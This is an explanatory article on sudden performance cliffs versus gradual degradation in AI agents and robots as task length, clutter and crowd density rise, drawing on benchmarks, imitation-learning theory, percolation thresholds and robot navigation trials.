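# Sharp performance cliffs as environment complexity rises, and how to find them before deployment

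## What a performance cliff is and how to tell one from a slope

A performance cliff is a large drop in an AI system's success rate over a small increase in the difficulty of its environment. On a slope, performance declines gradually. People mostly ask which to expect when they are deciding whether a software agent, robot or driverless car is ready for release.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine language models a tool-use task in which the model follows a hidden chain of links to a target and has to inspect each link to find the next. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B reached the target in every trial when the chain was 2 or 4 steps long, in 87% of trials at 8 steps, and in 13% at 16 steps.

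The difficulty variable is the quantity that a tester raises from level to level, here the number of steps. The success curve plots the share of attempts that succeed against that variable. A cliff is a place where the curve drops a lot over a small increase in difficulty. How large the drop and how small the increase must be is a matter of convention, and most authors don't specify it. Nuclear engineers have worried about the same thing for longer. The safety glossary of the IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, defines a "cliff edge effect" as an abrupt change from one plant state to another caused by a small deviation in one parameter.

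Graceful degradation is a gradual fall in success that leaves partial or safe function as difficulty rises. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards institute's risk-management framework, lists the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary" as part of resilience. The ISO/IEC/IEEE software vocabulary (2017) calls partial function "fail soft" and safe function "fail safe". A traffic light is fail soft if it keeps alternating between red and green after its yellow lamp fails, and fail safe if it reverts to blinking red in all directions. A success curve shows neither property. A delivery robot scores zero whether it stops and calls for help or drives into a crowd, so a tester also needs a record of what happened in the failures.

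### Density, length and novelty

An environment can get harder as its density, task length or novelty increases. Density is the number of things the system must handle at once, such as obstacles on a floor, pedestrians at a crossing or tools on a menu. Task length is the number of steps the system must complete, each relying on the ones before it. Novelty is how far the environment differs from what the system met in training or testing.

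*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) separately varied density (the number of available tools) and length (the number of turns), using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent. The agent's score fell from 78.2 with one tool to 62.3 with seven, and from 82.3 on one-turn tasks to 51.2 on seven-turn tasks. *GuardianAgentBench* interprets this as evidence that planning over many steps is the tighter bottleneck. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many extra tools equal one extra turn. But it shows that a system can have a different curve for each kind of difficulty, and a single test on "complex" cases would have blended the two.

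Novelty is harder to quantify than the number of pedestrians or steps because a tester has to choose how to measure it, and the shape of the curve depends on that choice. It still belongs in any release test because NIST asks that a robust system limit harm to people even in settings its makers did not expect. On a real street, all three tend to rise together. A busy junction has more road users than a quiet one, requires more decisions in a row, and is more likely to contain something unusual.

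### Why the shape matters for a release

Suppose a company wants to send a robot into warehouses with 40 obstacles but can only test it with 5, 10 and 15. If the success rates are 97%, 93% and 88%, the engineers can see a downward trend. If they are 97%, 97% and 96%, the robot may cope with 40 obstacles or fail completely at 20, and these tests can't show which.

Qwen2.5-72B is an example. Mittal points out that a review that stopped at 4 steps would have supported approving it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had already dropped to 47% at 4 steps on the same task, so the same review would have revealed its weakness.

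The shape also affects what an operator can do afterwards. On a slope, the operator can set a limit, such as no more than 20 obstacles, and accept a known failure rate. If the limit is slightly too high, the damage is slight. Near a cliff, the same small mistake can make the system mostly useless. A slow drift in how customers use the product can do the same, and the company may not notice the drift until performance has collapsed.

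### How scoring and axes change the picture

The same behaviour can look gentle or sharp depending on how it is scored and plotted. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps, and each object in the room adds 0.1 percentage points to its chance of getting a step wrong. Errors are independent, and one error fails the task. With 20 objects, the agent gets 98% of steps right, so it completes the task $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, of the time.

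| Objects in the room | Steps right | Whole task right | Average steps done before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 19.0 |
| 10 | 99% | 81.8% | 18.0 |
| 20 | 98% | 66.8% | 16.3 |
| 40 | 96% | 44.2% | 13.4 |
| 80 | 92% | 18.9% | 9.3 |
| 160 | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy per step falls 15.5 points, while success on the whole task falls 87 points. Accuracy per step never drops suddenly, so the steep fall in task success comes entirely from requiring all 20 steps to be right.

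On a linear horizontal axis, the whole-task curve is steepest at the left and then flattens, without a sudden drop. Each extra object lowers success by about 1.7 percentage points between 5 and 10 objects, and by about 0.2 between 80 and 160. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling the same width, the same six numbers form an S that is steepest between 20 and 80 objects. A reader could easily mistake that steep stretch for a critical point, meaning the value of the difficulty variable at which success collapses. A coarse grid makes this mistake more likely. A tester who tries only 5 and 80 objects sees success fall from 90% to 19% and cannot tell this curve from one with a real cliff at, say, 50.

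Researchers have long argued about this effect, mainly in relation to model size. Around 2022, several groups reported "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain suddenly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token (a word fragment or digit) right with probability $p$, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens exactly right with probability roughly $p^L$, which curves sharply as $p$ changes. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly $L(1-p)$, which is linear in $p$.

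They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to jump as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens would need correcting, the improvement was smooth. They also varied the length of the answer from one digit to five, which bears most directly on success curves because length is a difficulty variable. Exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with length, while the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to it. When they added test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic at all scored a little above chance.

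Schaeffer and colleagues found that two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tasks. Neither metric gives credit for a near miss. The team also produced sudden jumps deliberately by changing how they scored image classifiers. Classifiers that improved smoothly appeared to acquire a skill suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

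The obvious reply is that near misses are often worthless. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, who helped define the term, gives the example of 15 + 23. The answer is 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not very useful. This is surely right for a release decision. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number has failed, and 19 completed steps are little use to a customer who needs 20. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete in training, whose jump height improves smoothly while the share of jumps that clear a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. It argues that much real work, especially reasoning, requires a series of parts to all go right, so the sharp curve describes the task fairly.

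So a cliff that comes from the scoring rule can still be a cliff for the user, but there is a better chance of seeing it coming. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the general case, in which the benchmark reports the probability that some continuous score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and that probability can change abruptly while $Z$ changes gradually. For example, a robot might pass obstacles with 50 centimetres to spare, then 35, then 20, then 5, as its surroundings fill up. Its success curve is flat because it has had no collisions, but anyone who had measured the clearance would expect them soon.

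Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style benchmarks using the model's probability for the correct answer and the Brier score, a squared error on such probabilities. Both measures are continuous, and both still showed a tipping point once the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that discontinuities remain in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also objects to the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call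 the last step a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote that nothing in their paper ruled out real emergent abilities.

### Checking a claimed cliff

The first thing to check is the spacing of the complexity levels, because widely spaced levels can make a slope look like a cliff. Qwen2.5-72B's big drop lies somewhere between 8 and 16 steps. It might have lost nine points with each added step, or the whole drop might have come at step 12. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) narrowed down a similar drop by testing more levels. They had agents move objects around a simulated set of rooms and raised the number of items to keep track of, with the limit on steps held at 40. When they tested 5, 10, 20 and 40 items, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly at 5 and zero at 20 and 40. A finer scan then put the break near 14. As the levels move closer together, a cliff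 stays steep, while a slope breaks up into smaller drops.

The scores in Mittal's table for this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per level, too few to measure the success rates precisely. At 95% confidence, 13 successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%, and 2 in 15 with one from about 4% to 38%. These ranges do not overlap, so the drop is real, but its size is uncertain. A decline may also have begun at levels where the table shows 100%, since even 15 successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate of 80%.

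Song and Cai ran 100 trials per setting and accepted a cliff only if a statistical test showed that the true drop between neighbouring levels exceeded 30 percentage points. To pass such a test with 100 runs at each level, the measured drop has to be about 45 points. With 15 runs it has to be about 70, so Qwen2.5-72B's 73-point drop would only just pass. Song and Cai also corrected for the number of comparisons. Anyone searching many models and tasks for cliffs should do the same, because a few steep drops will appear by chance.

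Last, it helps to know whether partial credit falls too. If it holds up while whole-task success collapses, strict scoring probably explains the shape of the curve, and a tester may be able to predict the collapse from accuracy on single steps. If both fall together, the system has more likely begun to behave differently. The result depends heavily on how the tester awards partial credit. In the imaginary example, the share of steps right falls only to 84%, but the number of steps completed before the first error falls from 19 to 5. When each step builds on the one before, that number may be the more accurate measure.

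In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) scored ten open models on 396 tasks by both full completion and partial credit. They divided each task into three to six weighted parts and sorted the tasks into four bands by how long a human would need. Mistral Nemo, one of the smaller models, fully completed 49% of attempts at tasks of up to 5 minutes and 15% at tasks of 5 to 30 minutes. Its partial credit fell by about as much, from 0.57 to 0.21, so the scoring rule cannot be the main cause of the drop. The drop may still not be a cliff, because the 5-to-30-minute band covers a sixfold range of task length, and a fairly even decline across that range would produce the same scores.

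## What theory predicts about gradual and sudden failure

An AI system can fail more often in harder environments for several reasons, and each gives the success curve a different shape. One way to compare the shapes is by the 90-to-10 factor, which is how many times harder the task has to get for success to fall from 90% to 10%. A factor close to 1 means a cliff, and a factor of 20 means a gradual decline.

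### Compounding errors

The earlier 20-step example is a case of compounding. Under the same assumptions, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$, its per-step reliability, completes a task of $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the task length at which success falls to a rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

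If an agent makes independent errors at a constant rate, its success falls gradually as the number of steps grows. With $p = 0.99$, success is 90% at about 10 steps, 50% at 69 and 10% at 229. The number of steps grows about 22-fold between 90% and 10% success, and this ratio is the same for every such agent because $p$ cancels out. An agent with $p = 0.999$ reaches each of these success rates at about ten times as many steps, so on a logarithmic axis its curve has the same shape, shifted to the right.

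Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes the same curve using the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of all two-hour tasks.

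Mittal concludes that success follows the $p^H$ law, but Qwen2.5-72B's results don't fit it. Under that law, the model's success rate at 8 steps implies about 75% at 16 steps, but its actual rate was 13%. Something made the later steps or the longer tasks harder for this model.

As the load rises, $p$ itself may drop, for example because the agent has more to keep track of. The table compares three imaginary agents that all make errors on 1% of steps in a 69-step task, but whose error rates change differently with the length of the task.

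| Error rate per step | 90% success | 50% success | 10% success | 90-to-10 factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 steps | 69 steps | 229 steps | 22 |
| Proportional to length | 27 steps | 69 steps | 126 steps | 4.7 |
| Proportional to length cubed | 43 steps | 69 steps | 93 steps | 2.2 |

The drop in $p$ can be too small to notice. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) considers a 10,000-token answer in which every token has to be right. The answer is fully correct about 37% of the time if $p$ is 0.9999, but less than 0.005% of the time if $p$ is 0.999. A tester who checked single tokens would need thousands of trials to tell the two values apart.

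### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A mistake can also change the situations the agent faces next. This is a known problem in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying recordings of an expert. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car halfway off the road, so a program that drifts there has little to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and each step costs at most 1, then the learner's expected cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. This form of the bound is from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). On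 some problems, the excess cost does grow with the square of the task length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives how expected loss grows with task length $T$. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, it makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Its expected loss is then roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$ steps while $\epsilon T$ is small. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the learner loses an average of about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately after every error, it would lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

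Quadratic growth produces a gradual decline rather than a cliff. In this example, the share of steps done properly falls to 90% at about 215 steps and to 10% at about 10,000, which is about 47 times as many. This decline is gentler than under plain compounding because the steps the learner did properly before getting lost still count. It is gradual only on average, though, since single runs either stay on course or go badly wrong.

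*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for language-model agents, discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. The survey therefore treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful null model, not as an established law.

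The quadratic bound also depends on how the system learned. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data. The extra loss is then about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake adds if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra loss grows only linearly with task length.

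Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner uses one rule for all steps. The learner must also train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. Growth remains quadratic if the learner needs a separate rule for each step.

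Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, as in physical movement. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which an imitator's error grows exponentially with task length, even though disturbances die out without intervention. The recorded demonstrations are consistent with two possible systems, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. The result applies to imitators that respond smoothly, with either no randomness or only simple added noise.

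Exponential growth in error produces a cliff. Suppose a robot starts each run between 0.5 and 2 millimetres off its path, its deviation grows by 10% per step, and it has 10 centimetres of clearance. Every run then fails between steps 42 and 56. A tester who stopped at 40 steps would see no failures.

In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues reduced the growth in error by having the robot commit to several actions at a time, a common practice in robotics. They also proved that plain imitation avoids the problem if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the problem in general.

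A language model's own mistakes can also make its later answers worse. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in the chat with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further, except in models that reasoned before answering.

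Khanal and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. Compounding would predict 33% on the longer tasks. They infer that agents persist in an error once they have made it. But if one error fails a task, persistence cannot lower the success rate. For example, if 100 runs of 10 steps contain 100 errors, about 35 runs will be error-free if the errors are independent, compared with 90 if the errors are all in ten runs. A steeper fall than compounding predicts requires a rising chance of the first fatal error, or early errors that would have been harmless if the agent had recovered.

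### Thresholds in the environment

Sometimes the task becomes impossible, whatever the agent does. Percolation theory studies when random networks connect. Suppose each block in an endless grid of streets is open with the same probability, independently of the others. An open route that goes on forever is certain to exist if that probability is above one half, but every open route ends if it is below.

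Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, applied this to a bird flying through randomly placed trees. The bird flies forward at a constant speed and can move sideways at up to a fixed speed. They proved that an endless collision-free path is certain to exist if the forward speed is below a critical value. Above that value, the bird is certain to hit a tree eventually, even if it knows the position of every tree in advance.

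Let $\rho$ be the number of trees per unit of area, $r$ their radius and $v$ the forward speed divided by the maximum sideways speed. Their bounds then work out as follows:

- no endless path exists if $\rho r^2 (v + 1/v)$ is above about 4.4
- an endless path exists if it is below about 0.14.

If trees have a radius of 1 metre and there is one per 100 square metres, this puts the critical speed between 14 and 440 times the sideways speed. The proof shows that a threshold exists but gives only a wide range for it. At high speeds, doubling the density of trees halves both ends of that range.

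To narrow down the critical speed, Karaman and Frazzoli simulated 200 forests of about 50,000 trees each for every combination of tree density and speed. The outcome changed sharply near the critical speed, and the change seemed sharper in larger forests. This is typical of a phase transition, in which a system's overall behaviour changes at a critical value, and changes more sharply the larger the system is.

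The cliff here appears as speed or density increases, rather than as distance does. At speeds above the upper limit, the chance of surviving for a time $T$ falls exponentially with $T$, much as it does when errors compound, so a short test flight may still succeed. Averaging over different places can also hide the threshold. If a forest is sparse with probability 0.7 and dense otherwise, a speed that only the sparse forest allows gives a 70% chance of an endless safe path. A bird that sees only nearby trees may also crash at speeds where a safe path exists.

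Problems with many constraints have a similar threshold, and solutions disappear more abruptly in larger problems. In a random 3-SAT problem, there are $n$ yes-or-no choices and $m$ constraints. Each constraint specifies an answer for three of the choices, and at least one of those answers has to match. Each constraint rules out one eighth of all combinations, so the average number of solutions is $2^n(7/8)^m$. With 20 choices, the average is about 24 solutions at 4 constraints per choice and 0.1 at 6. With 200 choices, the averages at the same ratios are about $6 \times 10^{13}$ and $4 \times 10^{-10}$.

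The average number of solutions drops below 1 at about 5.2 constraints per choice, but the real threshold is lower because a few problems with very many solutions inflate the average. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 4.267. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) proves that an exact threshold exists whenever each constraint names enough choices.

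In problems of ordinary size, the transition is still gradual. Wilson's *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* proves that the number of added constraints needed to lower the chance of a solution from two thirds to one third grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Making a problem four times larger can therefore narrow the transition, relative to the problem's size, to about half its width at best. *Approximating the satisfiability threshold for random k-XOR-formulas* shows the narrowing in a related problem, where each constraint fixes whether a sum is odd or even. The curves for the chance of a solution steepened as the number of variables rose from 100 to 400, and they crossed just below 0.92 constraints per variable.

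Even solvable problems are hardest near the threshold. Hazra and colleagues turned 3-SAT into puzzles about choosing a menu that satisfies a group of diners, and tested language models on both sides of the threshold. Most models did well on the easy puzzles, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did much better. Accuracy recovered beyond the threshold because "no solution" was then usually the right answer. A tester who counted only valid menus would have seen success fall and stay near zero.

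Testers can also unknowingly raise complexity past the threshold where a task becomes unsolvable. Lawsen points out that a puzzle benchmark by Shojaee and colleagues included river crossings with six or more travellers and a boat for three, which have no solution. The models scored zero on them.

### Fixed capacity

A system may have a fixed amount $C$ of memory, planning time or output space. If a task needs an amount $D$, the success rate is the probability that $D \le C$. When $D$ is the same on every attempt at a given complexity, the success rate drops from 1 to 0 as soon as $D$ exceeds $C$.

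In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, an output limit can cause sudden failure. Solving it with $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, and Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move. A model limited to 64,000 output tokens can write out the solution for 12 disks, which takes about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13, which takes about 82,000. Even a model that never made a mistake would therefore drop from 100% success to zero when the thirteenth disk was added. The collapse reported for most models came before 9 disks, so the limit cannot be the cause. Lawsen attributes it to the models stopping early to keep their answers short.

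If the capacity a task needs varies, the step becomes a steep curve. Suppose each object in a room takes 1 unit of planning time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot has 100 units. It succeeds about 98% of the time with 90 objects and 3% with 110. The 90-to-10 factor, by which the number of objects must grow for success to fall from 90% to 10%, is 1.14. For a robot with only 10 units it is 1.5, because random variation is larger relative to the total when there are few objects. Extra capacity therefore moves the cliff to a higher number of objects and makes it sharper.

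Whether failure is gradual or sudden also depends on how many of the items in memory the task needs. Suppose a memory holds 14 items and drops the rest. If the task needs one item at random, success is 70% with 20 items and 35% with 40, a gradual decline. If it needs every item, success drops to zero once there are 15. In Song and Cai's test, Claude Haiku 4.5's performance broke down near 14 items, which looks like the second case, although other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

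### Shared help

Many systems call on something they share with others, such as a remote operator, when they get stuck. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one operator handles them in order, taking a variable amount of time over each. The load is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up. The average time from asking for help to the end of the help is:

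$$W = \frac{S}{1 - \text{load}}$$

Here $S$ is the average time the operator spends on a request. Suppose $S$ is 2 minutes, and a car fails its task if it isn't moving again within 10 minutes.

| Load | Requests per hour | Average time | Helped within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 4 minutes | 92% |
| 0.9 | 27 | 20 minutes | 39% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 200 minutes | 5% |

Increasing the load by 10%, from 27 to 29.7 requests per hour, makes the average time ten times longer. At 30 or more, the queue has no stable average and keeps growing. With a larger team of operators, waits stay short until closer to full load, then rise more abruptly.

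The formula also assumes that cars get stuck independently, but a single event can make many of them ask for help at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did. A company can't find this kind of cliff by testing one car, however difficult the streets, because the load depends on the size of the fleet.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A steep curve rules out compounding at a constant error rate, but it fits most of the other mechanisms. To tell those apart, a tester has to change one factor at a time and see whether the drop occurs at a different level of complexity.

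| Mechanism | 90-to-10 factor in the examples | What to change or measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant compounding | 22 | Double the number of steps | The success rate squares |
| Error rate that rises with load | 2.2 to 4.7 | Give the same single step at low and high load | The step goes wrong more often at high load |
| Error feedback | 47, or below 1.4 with exponential growth | Insert or repair earlier mistakes | Accuracy on later steps changes |
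| Environment threshold | Closer to 1 in larger environments | Give the same cases to an exhaustive solver | The solver finds no solution either |
| Fixed capacity | 1.1 to 1.5 | Double the limit | The break moves to about twice the load |
| Shared help | 1.8 | Add agents without changing their tasks | Waiting times and failures rise |

These tests need care because one change can affect several things. Mittal limited the context window, the amount of text a model can draw on at once, and found that success fell faster as tasks got longer. Mittal takes this as evidence that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than the length of the context. But a smaller window also removes information the agent may need, so the result is also consistent with a capacity limit.

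Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, and several models solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. This suggests that they knew the method and that writing out every move was the obstacle, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Asking for a program also removed thousands of chances to make a mistake, so the test doesn't show whether the obstacle was the output limit or compounding errors. Raising the token limit while still asking for every move would better distinguish the two.

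Checking for an environment threshold is easiest in puzzles, where a solver can prove that no solution exists. On a real street, the closest substitute is a skilled human driver or a planner with a complete map. If either gets through where the system fails, the street was passable, but if both fail too, there may still be a route they all missed.

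## Robots among more obstacles and denser crowds

Researchers can vary the number of obstacles in a room or simulated corridor and count how often a robot gets through. The results depend heavily on whether the obstacles move.

### Static clutter

*Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (Perille, Truong and colleagues, 2020) introduced BARN, a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses ordered by several measures of difficulty. Each course is 5 metres square. A cellular automaton generates the obstacles by starting with a randomly filled grid and repeatedly filling or clearing each cell depending on its neighbours. The easiest courses are almost open, and the hardest leave gaps barely wider than the robot.

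In the yearly BARN Challenge, teams write software for the same small wheeled robot. The organisers run it 10 times on each of 50 courses that the teams haven't seen. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, describe the scoring in their report on the 2026 edition. A run that ends in a collision or misses the goal scores 0. Any other run scores

$$s = \frac{T^*}{\min(\max(T,\ 2T^*),\ 8T^*)}$$

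where $T$ is the time taken and $T^*$ is the time the shortest path would take at the robot's top speed of 2 metres per second. A successful run therefore earns between 0.125 and 0.5.

The 2026 winner, IN2BOT from the Beijing Institute of Technology, averaged 0.4975 out of a possible 0.5 per run in simulation, so it failed at most 2 of its 500 runs. It had no cliff in the simulated range, and the courses were too easy to find its limit. Other teams may have had cliffs that their averages don't show. EW-Glab, from Ewha Womans University in South Korea, averaged 0.4880, so it could have failed up to 12 runs, including all 10 on one course. The competition reports give only one average per team, so they don't show how success changed with difficulty.

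For the physical finals, the organisers built three courses from 200 cardboard boxes, leaving a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. Each team had one run per course without adjusting its software, then five timed runs with adjustments allowed. Only the best three timed runs on each course counted, so the official results look better than the robots' typical performance.

| Team | Success in simulation, at least | Official physical result | All timed physical runs |
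|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 99.5% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 15 |
| EW-Glab | 97.6% | 5 of 9 | 6 of 15 |
| Team Robo | 90.3% | 3 of 9 | 3 of 15 |
| UFAM + INDT | 96.3% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

Of the 12 runs without adjustments, one succeeded. The drop from simulation to the cardboard courses is large, but extra clutter is only one possible cause. The physical robots also had to use real sensors and motors, and wireless interference cut EW-Glab off from its robot for most of its session on the third course, where it had no successes. None of the four finalists used machine learning, so the results provide little evidence about learned systems.

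The 2025 edition, which Xiao and colleagues describe in a report with the same main title, comes closer to giving a success curve. It had three physical courses, each harder than the last. The winning team, RRSL from Michigan Technological University, finished 5 of 5 runs on the first course, 3 of 6 on the second and 1 of 6 on the third. The decline is steep, but it rests on 17 runs, and nobody measured how much harder each course was. RRSL had placed seventh in simulation, with a score of 0.3558.

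Another 2025 finalist, from the University of Virginia, pointed to a setting that can make robots fail abruptly in clutter. Many planners add padding around each obstacle on their map to keep the robot clear of it. The team found that the robot risked hitting boxes with too little padding and got stuck with too much. Suppose a robot is 40 centimetres wide and its planner adds 5 centimetres of padding on each side of a gap. The planner treats a 51-centimetre gap as open and a 49-centimetre gap as a wall. On any one course, the robot can therefore go from succeeding to failing when the narrowest gap shrinks by 2 centimetres. Its average success rate over many courses with different gaps would decline gradually.

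Few experiments vary the number of obstacles and report success at each level. Uppal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did so in *SPIN*, with a learned controller for a wheeled robot with an arm. They ran it 30 times at each of three levels of clutter in a simulated corridor 1 metre wide.

| Obstacles within 5 metres | Camera fixed forward | Camera the robot can turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% |
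| 2 to 3 | 53% | 97% |
| 5 | 20% | 93% |

Compounding can account for most of the apparent cliff in the fixed-camera column. If each obstacle ends the run with the same probability, 53% success with 2.5 obstacles implies 28% with 5. The measured 20% is 6 successes in 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Uppal and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to obstacles at the edge of the robot's view, which a fixed camera can miss. Both columns had the same amount of clutter, so the steep fall came from the robot's limited view.

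Adding obstacles can also have almost no effect on the success rate. *Optimal Path Planning with Localization constraints* (Mundane, Mishra and Sujit, 2026) simulated a drone flying without GPS. The drone estimates its position by tracking its own movements, and the error in that estimate grows until the drone passes a landmark, such as a mobile phone tower. The planner accepts a route only if the error stays below a limit along the whole route. As obstacle density rose from 1% to 20%, the success rate mostly stayed above about 90% for all three planning methods, with no steady decline.

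Landmark density had a much larger effect. With obstacles held at 5%, nearly every attempt succeeded at a landmark density of 10%, but very few did at 3% or 1%. To reach the goal, the drone needs a chain of landmarks that are close enough together, so there may be a threshold like the one in percolation theory. A tester who varied only the obstacles would have concluded that the system had no cliff. The obstacles in this study are also easy to plan around, because they never move and the planner has a complete map. Mundane and colleagues don't report the number of runs behind each success rate.

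### Why robots freeze in crowds

In a crowd, a robot can fail without hitting anything. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner rejects every way forward once its surroundings pass a certain level of complexity. It happens in four steps:

1. The robot's software predicts each person's path separately, as if nobody would react to the robot.
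2. Because the predictions are uncertain, it marks an area where each person might be. The area grows the further ahead it looks.
3. In a dense crowd, the areas merge and cover every route to the goal.
4. The planner rejects all of these routes as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Better prediction shrinks the marked areas but cannot always prevent freezing. Suppose people are walking towards the robot side by side. The robot and each person are 50 centimetres wide, and each prediction could be wrong by 60 centimetres to either side. Each person then blocks 170 centimetres, so the robot needs 220 centimetres between the centres of two neighbours to get through. With perfect predictions it would still need 100 centimetres. If the centres are 90 centimetres apart, the robot freezes even when it knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there.

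A human pedestrian would get through because the others would make room. If the two nearest people each move aside by 10 centimetres, the gap grows from 40 to 60 centimetres and the robot fits. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that predicting each individual perfectly does not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of this cooperation. In an example from Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, people start too close together for the robot to pass, but a planner that expects cooperation sends the robot forward anyway, and a path opens.

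Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty in the predictions has little to do with freezing. The example above supports the weaker claim that better predictions don't eliminate freezing. They reduce the spacing the robot needs from 220 to 100 centimetres, so it still freezes, but in a denser crowd.

A frozen robot has failed its task, but it may have failed safely if everyone else can avoid it. The University of Virginia team at the 2025 BARN Challenge found that stopping was not always enough, because a moving obstacle could still hit the stationary robot. They programmed their robot to back away until it no longer predicted a collision.

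### Trials with real people

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the cooperation argument with 488 runs in a university cafeteria. They compared a planner that models cooperation, one that doesn't, a simple reactive planner, and people steering the robot by remote control. The reactive planner used the "dynamic window" method, which considers only the speeds and turns the robot can reach in the next moment and picks a safe combination.

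*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that the reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. The cooperative planner did about as well as the human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre. The non-cooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

These are the most informative crowd results because the people were real and could react. The human operators also showed that the crowd was passable, so the limit came from the reactive planner. The figure of 0.55 people per square metre marks where the planner failed, but not how sharply its success rate fell. Success might have dropped from 90% to 10% between 0.5 and 0.6 people per square metre, or declined steadily from a much lower density until the researchers judged that the planner had failed.

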